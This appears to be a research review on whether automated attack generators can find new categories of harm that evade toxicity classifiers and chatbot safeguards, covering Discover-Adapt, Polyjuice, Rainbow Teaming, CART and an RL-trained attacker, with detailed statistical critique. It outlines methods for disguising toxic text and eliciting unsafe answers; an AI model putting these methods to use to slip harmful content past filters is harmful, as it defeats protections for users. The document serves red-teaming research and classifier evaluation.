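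An operator can write a specific rule only after learning that the harm exists. In the epidemic example, somebody had to notice the medical advice before anyone could write a rule about it. Supporters of human search can fairly say that a written policy only makes their discoveries quicker to use. That still helps, because noticing a few bad comments takes far less work than collecting thousands.

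Writing the rule takes some skill too. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the online-safety group ROOST, has advice on wording a policy and choosing its length. The operator also needs examples of the new harm to check whether the rule works. A new category may therefore need attack data only for testing, and a generator could supply that data.

OpenAI names two further limits. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and reasoning about every text takes a lot of time and computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power. To reduce this load in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to select relevant content, and Safety Reasoner examines only what they select. This arrangement could bring back the original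 gap, because a new kind of harm that looks unlike anything in the fast classifiers' training data may never reach the model that could have applied the policy to it.

### Four questions that evidence can settle

Using machine search to prepare classifiers for new harms depends on whether generators can produce attacks outside the categories they start from. A program that only turns insults into better-disguised insults can still expose weaknesses in a classifier, but people would have to supply every new category. If generators do reach new categories, the main argument for relying on people becomes much weaker.

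A withheld category may not resemble an unknown one. Lal and colleagues withheld each category only from the seeds, so the generator's training data may still describe it. A generator might therefore find threats in that category easily but never produce a harm that its training data doesn't describe. Success in the test would then be weak evidence about future harms, but failure would be more informative, since an unknown category should be at least as hard to reach.

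**Do classifiers already cover categories they weren't trained on?** If a classifier trained on insults also catches most threats, developers have less need to search for threatening texts in advance. Policy-conditioned classifiers can be tested on whether they apply a newly written rule as reliably as a familiar one. If classifiers did poorly on new categories or rules, developers would still need examples of each new harm, whether found by people or by automated methods.

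Attenberg and colleagues left open whether training a classifier on the attacks protects it against anything else. They warned that giving a model's biggest mistakes too much weight in training can be "catastrophic for learning", but noted that some successful methods give extra weight to errors. Other researchers have since run repeated rounds of human attack and retraining. If this training helps only with texts like those already found, developers can still use attacks to measure a classifier's gaps, but training on attacks from stronger attackers will not prepare it for the next new harm.

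## How attack generators work

A generator that starts from only insults has to get threats from another source, such as a thesaurus, a language model's training data or a list of harms that someone wrote before the search began. Generators differ in which of these sources they can draw on and in whether anything directs them to use it.

### Changing words

Lal and colleagues tested three methods that edit a seed a few words at a time. The crudest is EDA ("easy data augmentation"), which its inventors meant to produce extra training examples for text classifiers. For each comment, EDA randomly chooses whether to replace words with synonyms, insert a synonym of some word at a random place, swap two words or delete words. A swap might turn "Only a fool would vote for this budget" into "Only a budget would vote for this fool." The second method only replaces words with synonyms from WordNet,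 an electronic thesaurus.

Swapping in synonyms rarely moves a comment into a new harm category, because most synonyms of "fool", for example, are insults too. It can happen by accident when a word has several senses. A commenter who calls a candidate a clown and urges voters to "eliminate" him in the first round means that he should lose. If the program replaces "eliminate" with "annihilate", the comment starts to sound like a threat.

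CLARE, the third method, hides part of the text and has a language model fill the gap with something that fits the context but need not be a synonym. If CLARE hides "fool" in "Only a fool would vote for this budget", the model might propose "pensioner". The new sentence disparages an age group, so a category judge could reasonably call it an identity attack.

That is probably the best chance a word-level method has, but the TextAttack library's limits on changes of meaning work against it. "Pensioner" and "fool" mean different things, so a strict enough limit would reject the substitution because of the very change in meaning that makes it interesting.

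### Rewriting the whole comment

Polyjuice uses GPT-2, an early language model, to produce variations on a sentence, and the user chooses the type of change. Lal and colleagues used eight types:

- negation, which adds or removes a "not";
- quantifier, which changes words such as "all" or "some";
- lexical, which swaps a word for another of the same grammatical kind;
- resemantic, which replaces a phrase but keeps the sentence structure;
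- insert, which adds a qualification;
- delete, which removes one;
- restructure, which changes the structure of the sentence;
- shuffle, which moves key phrases around.

Polyjuice's eight control codes all describe grammar or wording, and none refers to harm. GPT-2 might insert a threatening phrase, but nothing steers it towards one or keeps harmful text harmful. For example, negating "He is a fool" produces "He is not a fool", which a classifier should accept. Polyjuice was built to make counterfactuals, which are altered sentences that help to explain or test a model. A changed label can be useful for that purpose, but in the discovery task it violates label retention.

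For plain rewriting, Lal and colleagues instructed PaLM 2 to keep the comment toxic but make the toxicity harder for a filter to detect. PaLM 2's training data covers far more kinds of harm than any thesaurus does. But the model doesn't need that knowledge to follow the instruction, because a politer version of the same insult is enough.

In the original Self-Refine method, a model criticises its own output and then improves it. In Lal and colleagues' version, PaLM 2 first explains why the comment is toxic, then uses the explanation to revise it in the same reply. The prompt doesn't include the target classifier's score, so the revision relies on PaLM 2's own prediction of what the classifier would detect.

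The explanation probably helps the generator disguise attacks but makes it less likely to find new categories of them. When the explanation describes why a comment is insulting, a revision based on it will tend to be another insult. This is consistent with the results when identity attack was the withheld category, where Self-Refine fooled the classifier more often than the five other baselines but produced the fewest identity attacks.

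### Discover-Adapt

Lal and colleagues' own method, Discover-Adapt, chooses the harm and writes the attack in separate steps. In the discover step, PaLM 2 names a subtype of toxicity. In the adapt step, it rewrites the seed to include that subtype, again trying to make the toxicity harder to detect.

Suppose the seed is the insult about the budget and the subtype is ageism. PaLM 2 might write, "This budget will delight anyone who stopped reading the news in 1975." The category judge then decides whether the new comment is an identity attack. The comment gets no credit for its subtype, because the test counts only the five CivilComments categories.

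Lal and colleagues tried three ways of obtaining subtypes:

- **In-Seed.** PaLM 2 lists the five main reasons why the seed is toxic, and the adapt step uses them one by one. Like Self-Refine, this begins with harm already in the comment, though the fourth or fifth reason may pick out something minor, such as a trace of snobbery in an insult about someone's job.
- **Constitutional 25.** PaLM 2 lists 25 subtypes of toxicity that occur in forum comments, and the adapt step applies every one of them to each seed. At one rewrite per subtype, 25 seeds would yield 625 texts.
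- **Constitutional 5.** The program samples five subtypes from the same list, which would yield 125 texts.

Any new category would come from the published list, which actually has 26 entries. The first entry is "threat", so the generator could receive that name even when threat is the withheld category. Lal and colleagues mention no step that removes it. About half the entries concern prejudice against a group, such as racism, sexism, ageism and classism, and most of those would count as identity attacks. No entry corresponds to sexually explicit content. The nearest to obscenity is "offensive", which PaLM 2 defined partly as vulgar.

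The method therefore gets a lot of help with some withheld categories and very little with others. When it produces an identity attack after PaLM 2 has listed racism, it has recalled a well-known harm and followed an instruction. The method also uses the list unpruned, whereas AART's developers edit their model's suggestions first.

Lal and colleagues compared the three sources with identity attack as the withheld category. The judge found identity attacks in 26% of the texts from Constitutional 5, 19.8% from Constitutional 25 and 13.4% from In-Seed. Lal and colleagues suggest that adapting a comment to diverse subtypes is the most likely way to reach a new category. That could explain why both versions of the list beat In-Seed, but not why five subtypes beat 25, since a random five should on average do as well as the whole list. The standard deviations are about five percentage points, so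 the difference between the two versions may be chance, or the five subtypes may have included unusually many prejudices.

The adapt step often fails when the subtype is far from the seed. In one case, PaLM 2 was supposed to move an insult towards spam but wrote another insult. Lal and colleagues note that people would find such conversions hard too. This is a problem for the whole approach, because seeds become less useful as new harms become less like the old ones.

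### Filling a grid

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, attack chatbots, not classifiers. They look for prompts that lead a chatbot to give an unsafe answer, and they want the prompts to be varied as well as effective. Their program keeps a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, such as role play, and each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. Each round has four steps:

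1. The program picks a prompt from the grid at random and chooses a different cell as its destination, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, first for the destination's risk category and then for its style.
3. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the old one.
4. The chatbot answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares that answer with the answer to the destination's current prompt. The prompt with the more unsafe answer takes the cell.

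Choosing the destination cell first keeps the language model from neglecting some categories. The full method, which moves prompts between cells, found more successful attacks than either a version that rewrote prompts only within their own cell or one that wrote each prompt from scratch. An attack on one kind of harm can therefore be a good starting point for an attack on another, which is encouraging for the discovery task.

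However, the search always targets a named category. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation and leave automatic discovery of new ones to future work. A leave-one-category-out test would make little sense for this method. Without the threat category in the grid, nothing would steer the search towards threats, but including it would give the program the category it was supposed to discover.

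A full grid also does not guarantee 100 different attacks. When the researchers switched off the wording filter, the share of successful prompts rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike because the search reused effective ones in several cells.

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold many prompts by keeping every prompt above a quality threshold. In one comparison, it ended with 10,418 prompts, while the original method kept 100. The axes are again risk category and attack style, fixed before the search, so the method produces far more prompts for each known harm but has no way to find harms outside those categories.

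The diversity score in *RainbowPlus* doesn't detect new categories either, because it measures how few words the prompts share. By that measure, "You are a fool" and "What an idiot" are completely different, although both are insults. "We know who voted for this budget" and "We know where everyone who voted for this budget lives" count as similar, although only the second is clearly a threat.

### Measuring coverage and novelty

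More recent methods explicitly aim for breadth. One of them, ASTRAL, generates tests to satisfy coverage criteria. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) reports that ASTRAL exposes substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed test sets do.

In December 2025, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, treated the search as an optimisation problem. Their program looks for prompts that cause severe failures in a chat model, across six categories that include leaking data and satisfying a metric without doing the task. It may keep at most 1,000 prompts, which must be sufficiently different from one another and must also reach a minimum coverage:

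coverage = (categories in which at least one prompt scores above the detection threshold) ÷ 6

Wei and colleagues set the minimum coverage at 0.8, so the prompts had to expose failures in at least five of the six categories. Coverage reaches its maximum of 1 when all six have a failure, and a seventh kind of failure, however serious, would not raise it.

They also measured novelty, as distance from the seeds and from patterns in public benchmarks. The full system found 47 vulnerabilities in the open model GPT-OSS-20B, 12 of which counted as novel. Without the coverage requirement, the search settled into two of the six categories but still found 10 novel patterns, so most of this novelty must consist of new ways to cause familiar failures. The design makes that likely, since the program varies a prompt's wording, grammar and context but preserves its core intent. Removing the diversity requirement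 reduced novelty more, to six patterns. The counts are small and come from one model.

Distance has an advantage over coverage because it can be measured without naming categories first. The score would only pick out attacks that lie far from everything known, but a person could then review them and might recognise a new kind of harm.

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, September 2026) combines 12 risk categories with nine capabilities, such as reasoning or the proper use of tools. One language model, the challenger, writes tests for a chatbot or a tool-using agent, and another judges the results. After a first pass through the risk categories, CART uses past failures to help decide where to test next.

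For each category, CART draws a random number from the distribution Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1), where f is the number of failures in n tests, and next tests the category with the highest draw. The average draw is 0.58 for a category with six failures in ten tests and 0.08 for one with no failures in ten. An untested category would average 0.5, with draws anywhere between 0 and 1, so it would still be tested regularly. CART also makes some choices at random and periodically returns to its seeds.

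The challenger must vary each new test, for example in language, format or the role that the user plays, and record what it varied. CART also labels each test as a replayed seed, an adapted seed or a test generated only from the list of categories, the chosen strategy and earlier results. An auditor can then check whether an apparently new finding began as a known benchmark case. However, the challenger could still reproduce a published attack from its training data, and the label would not show this.

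Learning from failures can narrow or widen a search. In the tests of tool-using agents, CART used more of its budget on malicious tool registration than on anything else, because that kept producing failures. But it also moved away from its seeds, which were benchmarks of harmful requests, and found chatbots making false claims about their own identity and refusing harmless requests. Both kinds of failure were already on its list. An operator can edit that list before a run, but the loop never adds to it.

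Zhang and colleagues also tried seven models as both challenger and judge, in all 49 pairings, against one chatbot. The choice of challenger accounted for 73.9% of the variation in failure rates, and the choice of judge for 5.6%. Results with PaLM 2 may therefore understate what a newer generator could do, though this experiment counted failures in listed categories and did not test whether a better challenger finds failures in unlisted ones.

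### Who supplies the categories

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. They conclude that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery", because the instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. The generators described above mostly fit this conclusion. The researchers also varied the instructions behind 22,500 attacks on chatbots, but they measured how often the attacks worked, not which harms they covered. Attacks worked more often when the instructions named a broad area of harm or one very specific harm than when they named something in between, and less often when the instructions defined the harm. A developer who gives a generator a carefully defined category may therefore get weaker attacks.

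Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) often adopted the harm definitions from the datasets they reused, one of which had 14 categories. One participant chose 22 categories before starting. Another first collected people's interactions with a model, then sorted them into six types of risk.

Sorting attacks into categories after generating them allows for a category that nobody expected, but none of the generators described here does this. Sorting would help only if the attacks already differed in kind, since the categories found in 10,000 insults would all be types of insult. In the table below, "no" in the last column means that a method can run without a list of harms from its user.

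| Method | What it changes | Possible source of a new category | Must the user supply the categories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA | Replaces, inserts, swaps or deletes random words | Accident | No |
| WordNet substitution | Replaces words with synonyms | A synonym for the wrong sense of a word | No |
| CLARE | Fills hidden parts of the text | A filler that changes whom or what the comment attacks | No |
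| Polyjuice | Makes one of eight types of change to wording or grammar | A phrase that GPT-2 happens to add | No |
| Plain rewriting | Rewords the comment to hide its toxicity | PaLM 2's training data, with nothing to prompt its use | No |
| Self-Refine | Explains the toxicity, then rewords the comment | PaLM 2's training data, but the explanation points back to the old category | No |
| Discover-Adapt, In-Seed | Moves the comment towards a subtype found in it | A minor harm already in the seed | No |
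| Discover-Adapt, Constitutional | Moves the comment towards a listed subtype | PaLM 2's own list | No |
| Rainbow Teaming | Rewrites a prompt for a chosen category and style | None outside the grid | Yes |
| RainbowPlus | Does the same, but keeps many prompts per cell | None outside the grid | Yes |
| Search by Wei and colleagues | Varies wording, grammar and context but keeps the intent | An unusual prompt that a person then examines | Yes, six |
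| CART | Writes new tests in the light of earlier failures | The challenger's training data, within the listed categories | Yes, 12 by default |

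## How often generators reach a withheld category

Lal and colleagues ran the leave-one-category-out test against Perspective's toxicity model. PaLM 2 was both the prompt-based generator and the judge of each text's category. Each rate is an average over ten draws of 50 texts, all made from 25 seeds.

The paper describes PaLM 2 as having 540 billion parameters, which is probably a mistake. According to Synced (2023), that was the size of its predecessor, PaLM. Google's technical report calls the largest PaLM 2 model "significantly smaller" (quoted in Willison, 2023), so it is unclear which model produced the results.

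### Results for the five categories

Lal and colleagues report full results for one method of each type: WordNet substitution, Polyjuice and Discover-Adapt. The table shows each method's means and standard deviations in per cent. The last column is the product of the first two rates, which is the joint rate expected if fooling the classifier and falling in the withheld category were independent.

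| Withheld category | Method | Adversarial success | Dimensional diversity | Joint rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | WordNet | 6.0 ± 0.00 | 10.0 ± 0.00 | 0.0 ± 0.00 | 0.6 |
| | Polyjuice | 43.6 ± 2.15 | 7.4 ± 1.56 | 2.8 ± 1.33 | 3.2 |
| | Discover-Adapt | 21.6 ± 6.05 | 26.0 ± 4.73 | 5.0 ± 3.82 | 5.6 |
| Sexually explicit | WordNet | 20.0 ± 0.00 | 16.0 ± 0.00 | 0.0 ± 0.00 | 3.2 |
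| | Polyjuice | 46.2 ± 3.85 | 8.1 ± 1.03 | 0.0 ± 0.00 | 3.7 |
| | Discover-Adapt | 31.5 ± 1.86 | 14.1 ± 1.06 | 3.5 ± 1.86 | 4.4 |
| Insult | WordNet | 16.0 ± 0.00 | 24.0 ± 0.00 | 0.0 ± 0.00 | 3.8 |
| | Polyjuice | 35.1 ± 4.19 | 5.1 ± 1.54 | 0.0 ± 0.00 | 1.8 |
| | Discover-Adapt | 26.2 ± 4.74 | 18.5 ± 3.56 | 3.6 ± 1.02 | 4.8 |
| Obscene | WordNet | 18.0 ± 0.00 | 34.0 ± 0.00 | 2.0 ± 0.00 | 6.1 |
| | Polyjuice | 47.8 ± 4.24 | 13.8 ± 2.44 | 0.8 ± 0.80 | 6.6 |
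| | Discover-Adapt | 32.4 ± 5.43 | 17.6 ± 5.71 | 1.2 ± 0.98 | 5.7 |
| Threat | WordNet | 12.0 ± 0.00 | 18.0 ± 0.00 | 0.0 ± 0.00 | 2.2 |
| | Polyjuice | 48.6 ± 3.10 | 13.2 ± 2.99 | 5.4 ± 1.80 | 6.4 |
| | Discover-Adapt | 21.6 ± 6.05 | 14.0 ± 5.73 | 2.6 ± 1.80 | 3.0 |

The highest joint rate is 5.4%, for Polyjuice with threat withheld. Discover-Adapt has the next highest, 5.0%, with identity attack withheld. Six of the 15 joint rates are zero. Averaged over the five categories, the joint rate is 3.2% for Discover-Adapt, 1.8% for Polyjuice and 0.4% for WordNet.

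Polyjuice fooled the classifier most often, averaging 44%, compared with 27% for Discover-Adapt and 14% for WordNet. But WordNet had the highest average diversity, at 20%, compared with 18% for Discover-Adapt and 10% for Polyjuice.

WordNet's lead is odd, because swapping in synonyms shouldn't make a third of a batch obscene. PaLM 2 would probably have labeled many of the seeds obscene before the program changed a word, although most human raters had not. If so, WordNet's diversity is a rough baseline for a generator that barely changes its seeds.

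Discover-Adapt beats that baseline only for identity attacks (26% against 10%). It is below the baseline in the other four categories, and Polyjuice is below it in all five. A generator that disguises a comment may also remove existing obscenity, so a rate below the baseline doesn't prove that the generator never adds any. Lal and colleagues don't report how PaLM 2 classified the unaltered seeds, which would have settled the question, so the experiment gives clear evidence only that Discover-Adapt moves comments into the identity attack category.

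### What naming a subtype changed

Lal and colleagues ran four more methods with identity attack withheld. The full comparison for that category, in per cent, is as follows.

| Method | Adversarial success | Identity attacks | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 57.2 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Plain rewriting | 48.2 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| Polyjuice | 43.6 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Discover-Adapt | 21.6 | 26.0 | 5.0 |
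| CLARE | 8.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| WordNet | 6.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| EDA | 2.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 |

The most useful comparison is between plain rewriting and Discover-Adapt. Both ask PaLM 2 to make a comment's toxicity harder to detect, but only Discover-Adapt names a subtype to work in. Naming a subtype raised the share of identity attacks from 7.4% to 26.0%, but adversarial success fell from 48.2% to 21.6%, so the rate of meeting both criteria only doubled.

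None of Self-Refine's successful attacks was an identity attack, but only about one would be expected in a batch of 50 texts. About 29 of the 50 fooled the classifier and two were identity attacks, so if identity attacks succeeded as often as other texts, about one would have fooled it.

The 26.0% comes from Constitutional 5, the best of the three sources of subtypes. In-Seed's 13.4% lies between the figures for EDA and CLARE, which only edit words, so the advantage seems to come from PaLM 2's list. Choosing the version that did best on this same category also slightly raises the results in the main table. Lal and colleagues give no joint rates for the other two versions.

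Constitutional 25 uses the whole list, so its 19.8% gives a rough idea of how often PaLM 2 followed its instructions. Half the listed subtypes are prejudices against a group, so about half the texts would have been identity attacks if PaLM 2 had always followed the subtype and recognised the result. At 19.8%, at most about two in five requests for those subtypes can have worked.

Lal and colleagues say that PaLM 2 often either paraphrases the comment without adding a category or departs from the requested subtype, as in the failed move towards spam. They call the second error the most common but give no counts.

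A paraphrase can still count towards adversarial success, which may explain why Self-Refine and plain rewriting score so well. An unfaithful adaptation often fails on both measures.

### Are new harms easier to catch?

Joint rates are lower than the products in all 15 rows of the main table, averaging 1.8% against 4.1%. If fooling the classifier were unrelated to reaching the withheld category, joint rates would scatter around the products. The four extra methods tested on identity attacks also have joint rates below their products.

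A single row proves little. For Discover-Adapt and identity attack, 21.6% times 26.0% is 5.6%, and the observed rate was 5.0%, a difference of about a third of one text in a batch of 50. Pooling WordNet's five batches gives a better test. Of their 250 texts, 36 fooled Perspective and 51 fell in the withheld category. By chance, about eight texts would be in both groups, but only one text was.

The gap is widest for obscenity, where about 6% of Polyjuice's obscene texts fooled the classifier, compared with 55% of its other texts. For threats, the figures were 41% and 50%. This makes sense because an obscene comment usually contains a word that any toxicity classifier has learned to recognise, while a threat can consist entirely of polite words. Making the new harm explicit therefore probably helps the classifier catch it, at least when the harm is in the words themselves. The drop in adversarial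 success from plain rewriting to Discover-Adapt fits this explanation.

However, WordNet shows the same pattern, although it hardly changes the seeds. Some comments are more blatant than others, and both Perspective and PaLM 2 recognise blatant harm more easily. Texts that are no longer harmful would also produce a shortfall, because they count as fooling the classifier in the paper but belong to no harm category.

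To see how large that effect could be, suppose 30 of 100 generated texts are harmless. Of the other 70, a fifth fool the classifier and, independently, a fifth fall in the withheld category. Counting the harmless texts, adversarial success is 44%. Diversity is 14%, so the product is 6.2%, but the joint rate is only 2.8%. Polyjuice is the most likely to show this effect, since its edits can negate an insult. Telling these explanations apart would require someone to check which texts were still harmful.

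The conflict between adversarial success and diversity accounts for only part of the low joint rates. Without it, Discover-Adapt's average joint rate would rise from 3.2% to about 4.7%. A much better generator would have to raise one or both.

### Two or three texts

A 5% success rate on 50 texts means two or three successes. With two, the 95% confidence interval for the generator's true rate is about 0.5% to 14%, and with three it is about 1% to 17%. A result of zero is no more certain, since a generator with a true rate of 5% would produce no successes in about one of every 13 batches of 50. With identity attack withheld, Discover-Adapt's lead over Polyjuice is about one text.

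The samples were far too small to rank the methods. An 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 5% from one of 2.5% would require about 900 independent texts per method. Rewritings of the same 25 comments are not independent, so even 900 of them might not be enough.

The standard deviations make the results look more precise than they are. Those for WordNet, EDA and CLARE are all exactly zero, probably because each method produced only 50 texts, so every draw of 50 returned the same ones. Polyjuice's draws must also have overlapped heavily, because its adversarial success varied by only two to four percentage points between draws, while fresh samples of 50 would vary by about seven.

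Some of the published figures also conflict with the description of the experiment. Ten draws of 50 texts make 500, so every mean should be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points. Seven are not, including Discover-Adapt's 31.5% and 14.1%. All seven are in the rows for sexually explicit comments and insults, so either those categories were sampled differently or the numbers contain errors.

Lal and colleagues also report the same adversarial success for Discover-Adapt, 21.6 ± 6.05, on both identity attack and threat. They might have used the same generated texts for both categories if the seeds lacked both labels, but the other two methods have different figures for the two categories. A copying error is at least as likely, and would make the comparison with the product for Discover-Adapt on threats unreliable as well.

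Lal and colleagues write that WordNet fooled the classifier less than 10% of the time, but their table lists 6% for identity attack and between 12% and 20% for the other categories. They also write that Polyjuice had the highest adversarial success of all methods, although plain rewriting and Self-Refine both had higher success on identity attack.

These problems cast more doubt on the ranking of the methods than on the overall finding. Fifteen joint rates were below 6% and averaged under 2%, which is good evidence that these generators rarely succeeded with these seeds.

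### Training an attacker for goals it hasn't seen

Training a generator to attack might work better than prompting it. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write prompts that make chatbots misbehave. They then tested it on kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training. Their method changes the generator's weights, which the rules of the 2024 task forbid.

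They trained the model on 15 goals, most of them forms of abusive or sexual language, such as making a chatbot write an insult or a threat. Their six listed unseen goals concern computer code instead. They include getting a chatbot to write malware and getting it to write programs that rely on software packages that don't exist. The training has four steps:

1. A larger model reads a description of the goal. It writes specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise such a request, and five yes-or-no questions for checking whether a chatbot's answer achieved it.
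2. The attacking model receives the goal with one example and one disguise, and writes a prompt.
3. The target chatbot answers, and a judge model applies the five questions.
4. The attacking model earns a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for a badly formatted reply. Reinforcement learning then adjusts its weights so that it earns more.

For the unseen goals, Padmakumar and colleagues replaced the judge with detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The detectors are programs that mostly search the text for patterns. The baseline was the untrained Qwen3-8B, which received equally detailed prompts.

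Training raised the model's average success rate from 33.9% to 85% on the training goals and from 20.9% to 29.4% on unseen goals. Another version, trained against a different chatbot, reached 37.8% on unseen goals. The 29.4% figure is the fairer estimate, because Padmakumar and colleagues selected the version that produced it by its performance on the training goals, before looking at the unseen ones.

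Training added about 51 percentage points on familiar goals and eight on unfamiliar ones. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, since different evaluators measured them, but they suggest that much of the learned skill was specific to the training goals. The effect of longer training also suggests this, since success on familiar goals was highest after three passes through the training data, while success on some unfamiliar goals peaked earlier.

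The detectors can overcount or undercount successes. The malware detector looks only for code, so it can count a harmless fragment as a success, and it misses programs in languages it doesn't recognise. On some unseen goals, both the trained and untrained models scored zero because the prompt-writing step had drifted from the goal. In one case, the detector looked for an image link, but the prompts didn't make clear that the answer had to contain an image.

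Successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more varied than those from the best trained models. When Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward for variety, one version improved on unseen goals and produced more varied attacks, but in other runs training collapsed.

The 29.4% cannot be compared directly with the 5% of the 2024 experiment. The trained model had never practised eliciting malware, but at test time it received the goal in words, an example and a disguise. The equivalent in the discovery task would be to withhold threats from the seeds and then tell the generator to write a threat. Padmakumar and colleagues found that skill at attacking carries over to some extent to a newly named harm, which supports having people name the harm and a program write the attacks.

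Other recent automated attackers also work within harm categories named in advance. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned by attacking other models as they trained. In one test, it attacked a coding agent in ten scenarios it had not seen, all with the goal of stealing data. Wei and colleagues report that their search, which covered six fixed categories, found vulnerabilities 3.9 times as fast as human experts with the same number of queries.

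### How instructions steer the search

Discover-Adapt's results depended heavily on what its instructions named. Feffer and colleagues tested more systematically how instructions influence attacks against chatbots. They had a language model adapt five sets of instructions, written for human red-teamers, to each of physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy. For each area of harm, they wrote a broad, a narrower and a very specific version.

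The same attacking model then used all 45 versions against five chatbots, and a judge model scored the 20,812 usable answers. Broad instructions succeeded in 18.3% of cases, narrower ones in 16.1% and very specific ones in 17.3%.

The recovery in success with the most specific instructions came entirely from psychological harm, where success rose from 16.0% to 22.7%. In the other two areas, success fell each time the instructions became more specific, from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. GLM-5.2, a large chatbot, gave harmful answers to 13.9% of the attacks generated from broad instructions about physical harm, but only 5.3% of those generated from the most specific ones. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm triggers refusals. This resembles the trade-off in Discover-Adapt, although a chatbot's refusal and a classifier's score are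 different defences.

Generators succeeded in 21.7% of cases when their instructions included examples, compared with 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded in 15.1% of cases when the instructions defined harm, compared with 18.7% when they did not. These two comparisons are weaker evidence than the one on precision, because each of the five original sets of instructions either had the feature or lacked it. With so few sets, some other difference between them may explain the results.

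The choice of harm area affected the odds of success nearly as much as the choice of chatbot. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change of harm area altered the odds by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of chatbot altered them by a factor of 1.31. The researchers conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

That conclusion is sensible, but an experiment that counts only successful attacks can't test it directly. Repeating the 2024 task with varied instructions would show whether an open-ended request leads a generator to cover harms that nobody named. Interviews in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* suggest that preset lists limit what human practitioners look for. Participants defined diversity within their existing categories and so overlooked risks outside them.

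### Repeating the experiment

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 2024 task with a current language model, so the task's low joint rates describe generators from 2023 and earlier. A newer model would probably follow the requested subtype more faithfully, which should reduce the most common failure, but it might also refuse to write abusive comments. Feffer and colleagues had to turn off their attacking model's step-by-step reasoning because it led to refusals.

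Even before Jigsaw closes Perspective, an exact repeat is difficult because, according to VIPS, PaLM 2 is deprecated on Google's cloud service. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but these can't be used to score newly generated attacks.

Jigsaw may also have retrained Perspective since the experiment. According to Hartmann and colleagues, rescoring with a later version once changed the ranking of 37 language models in a toxicity benchmark. A useful rerun would therefore need a fixed, downloadable classifier, such as Detoxify, and far more seeds and texts. Polyjuice and the word-level methods don't depend on PaLM 2, so researchers could run them alongside a current model to see how much of any change comes from the new classifier.

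## Whether a withheld category can stand in for an unknown one

More seeds and a newer generator would make the joint rates more precise, but would not show whether those rates apply to harms nobody has named yet. Whether they do depends on how closely the withheld category resembled an unknown one, and on whether PaLM 2's verdicts and the success counts were accurate.

### Four places to withhold a category

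A researcher can withhold a harm category from the seeds, the generator's training data, the target classifier's training data or the judge's list of categories. An unknown harm would be missing from all four. Lal and colleagues withheld each category only from the seeds.

| Place | What a success would show if the category were missing there | The category in the 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | The generator can move away from its examples | Absent |
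| Generator's training data | The generator can produce a harm it has never read about | Almost certainly present |
| Classifier's training data | The attack exposes a harm that the developers had not covered | Almost certainly present, since Perspective scores all five categories or a close equivalent |
| Judge's list | Someone can recognise a harm without being told to look for it | Present, since PaLM 2 received a question that named it |

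Discover-Adapt gave its generator even more help, because its list of subtypes could name the withheld category or something very close to it.

PaLM 2 had already learned what threats and identity attacks were, so these categories were easier to discover than a real future harm would be. Attacks in them were also harder to get past Perspective, because its developers knew about these categories too. If Perspective had missed every identity attack that Discover-Adapt wrote, the joint rate would have been 26% instead of 5%. A classifier with no training on identity attacks would probably produce a rate between the two, because it could still catch an insult in the same comment.

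The low joint rates are therefore good evidence that these generators rarely find gaps in a classifier that already covers the category, but weaker evidence about a classifier that does not cover it. The low diversity figures are more likely to hold for an unknown category, because they do not depend on the classifier and examples of an unknown harm should be at least as hard for the generators to write.

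A reasonable defence of the test is that it must use a category somebody knows, because nobody can count successes in a category without naming it. However, this only justifies giving the category to the judge when it scores the texts, and doesn't justify earlier exposure to it in the generator or the classifier.

### Errors of the category judge

Lal and colleagues tested PaLM 2 as a judge on human-labelled comments. For each category, half the comments belonged to it, so guessing would have scored 50%. PaLM 2 scored 85.6% for sexually explicit content, 85.1% for obscenity, 84.0% for identity attack, 79.3% for threat and 76.5% for insult. They concluded that they could rely on it to label the generated texts.

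Accuracy combines two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of real identity attacks that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of other texts that it correctly rejects. The rate that the judge reports depends on both:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The last part of the sum consists of false alarms. They matter most for rare categories, because nearly every text is then a possible false alarm. Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges:

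true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lal and colleagues do not report sensitivity and specificity separately. If PaLM 2 made both kinds of error at the same rate on identity attacks, sensitivity and specificity would each be 84%, and it would find an identity attack in 16% of texts that had none. Correcting for these errors would lower Discover-Adapt's observed 26.0% to (0.26 + 0.84 − 1) ÷ 0.68, or 14.7%.

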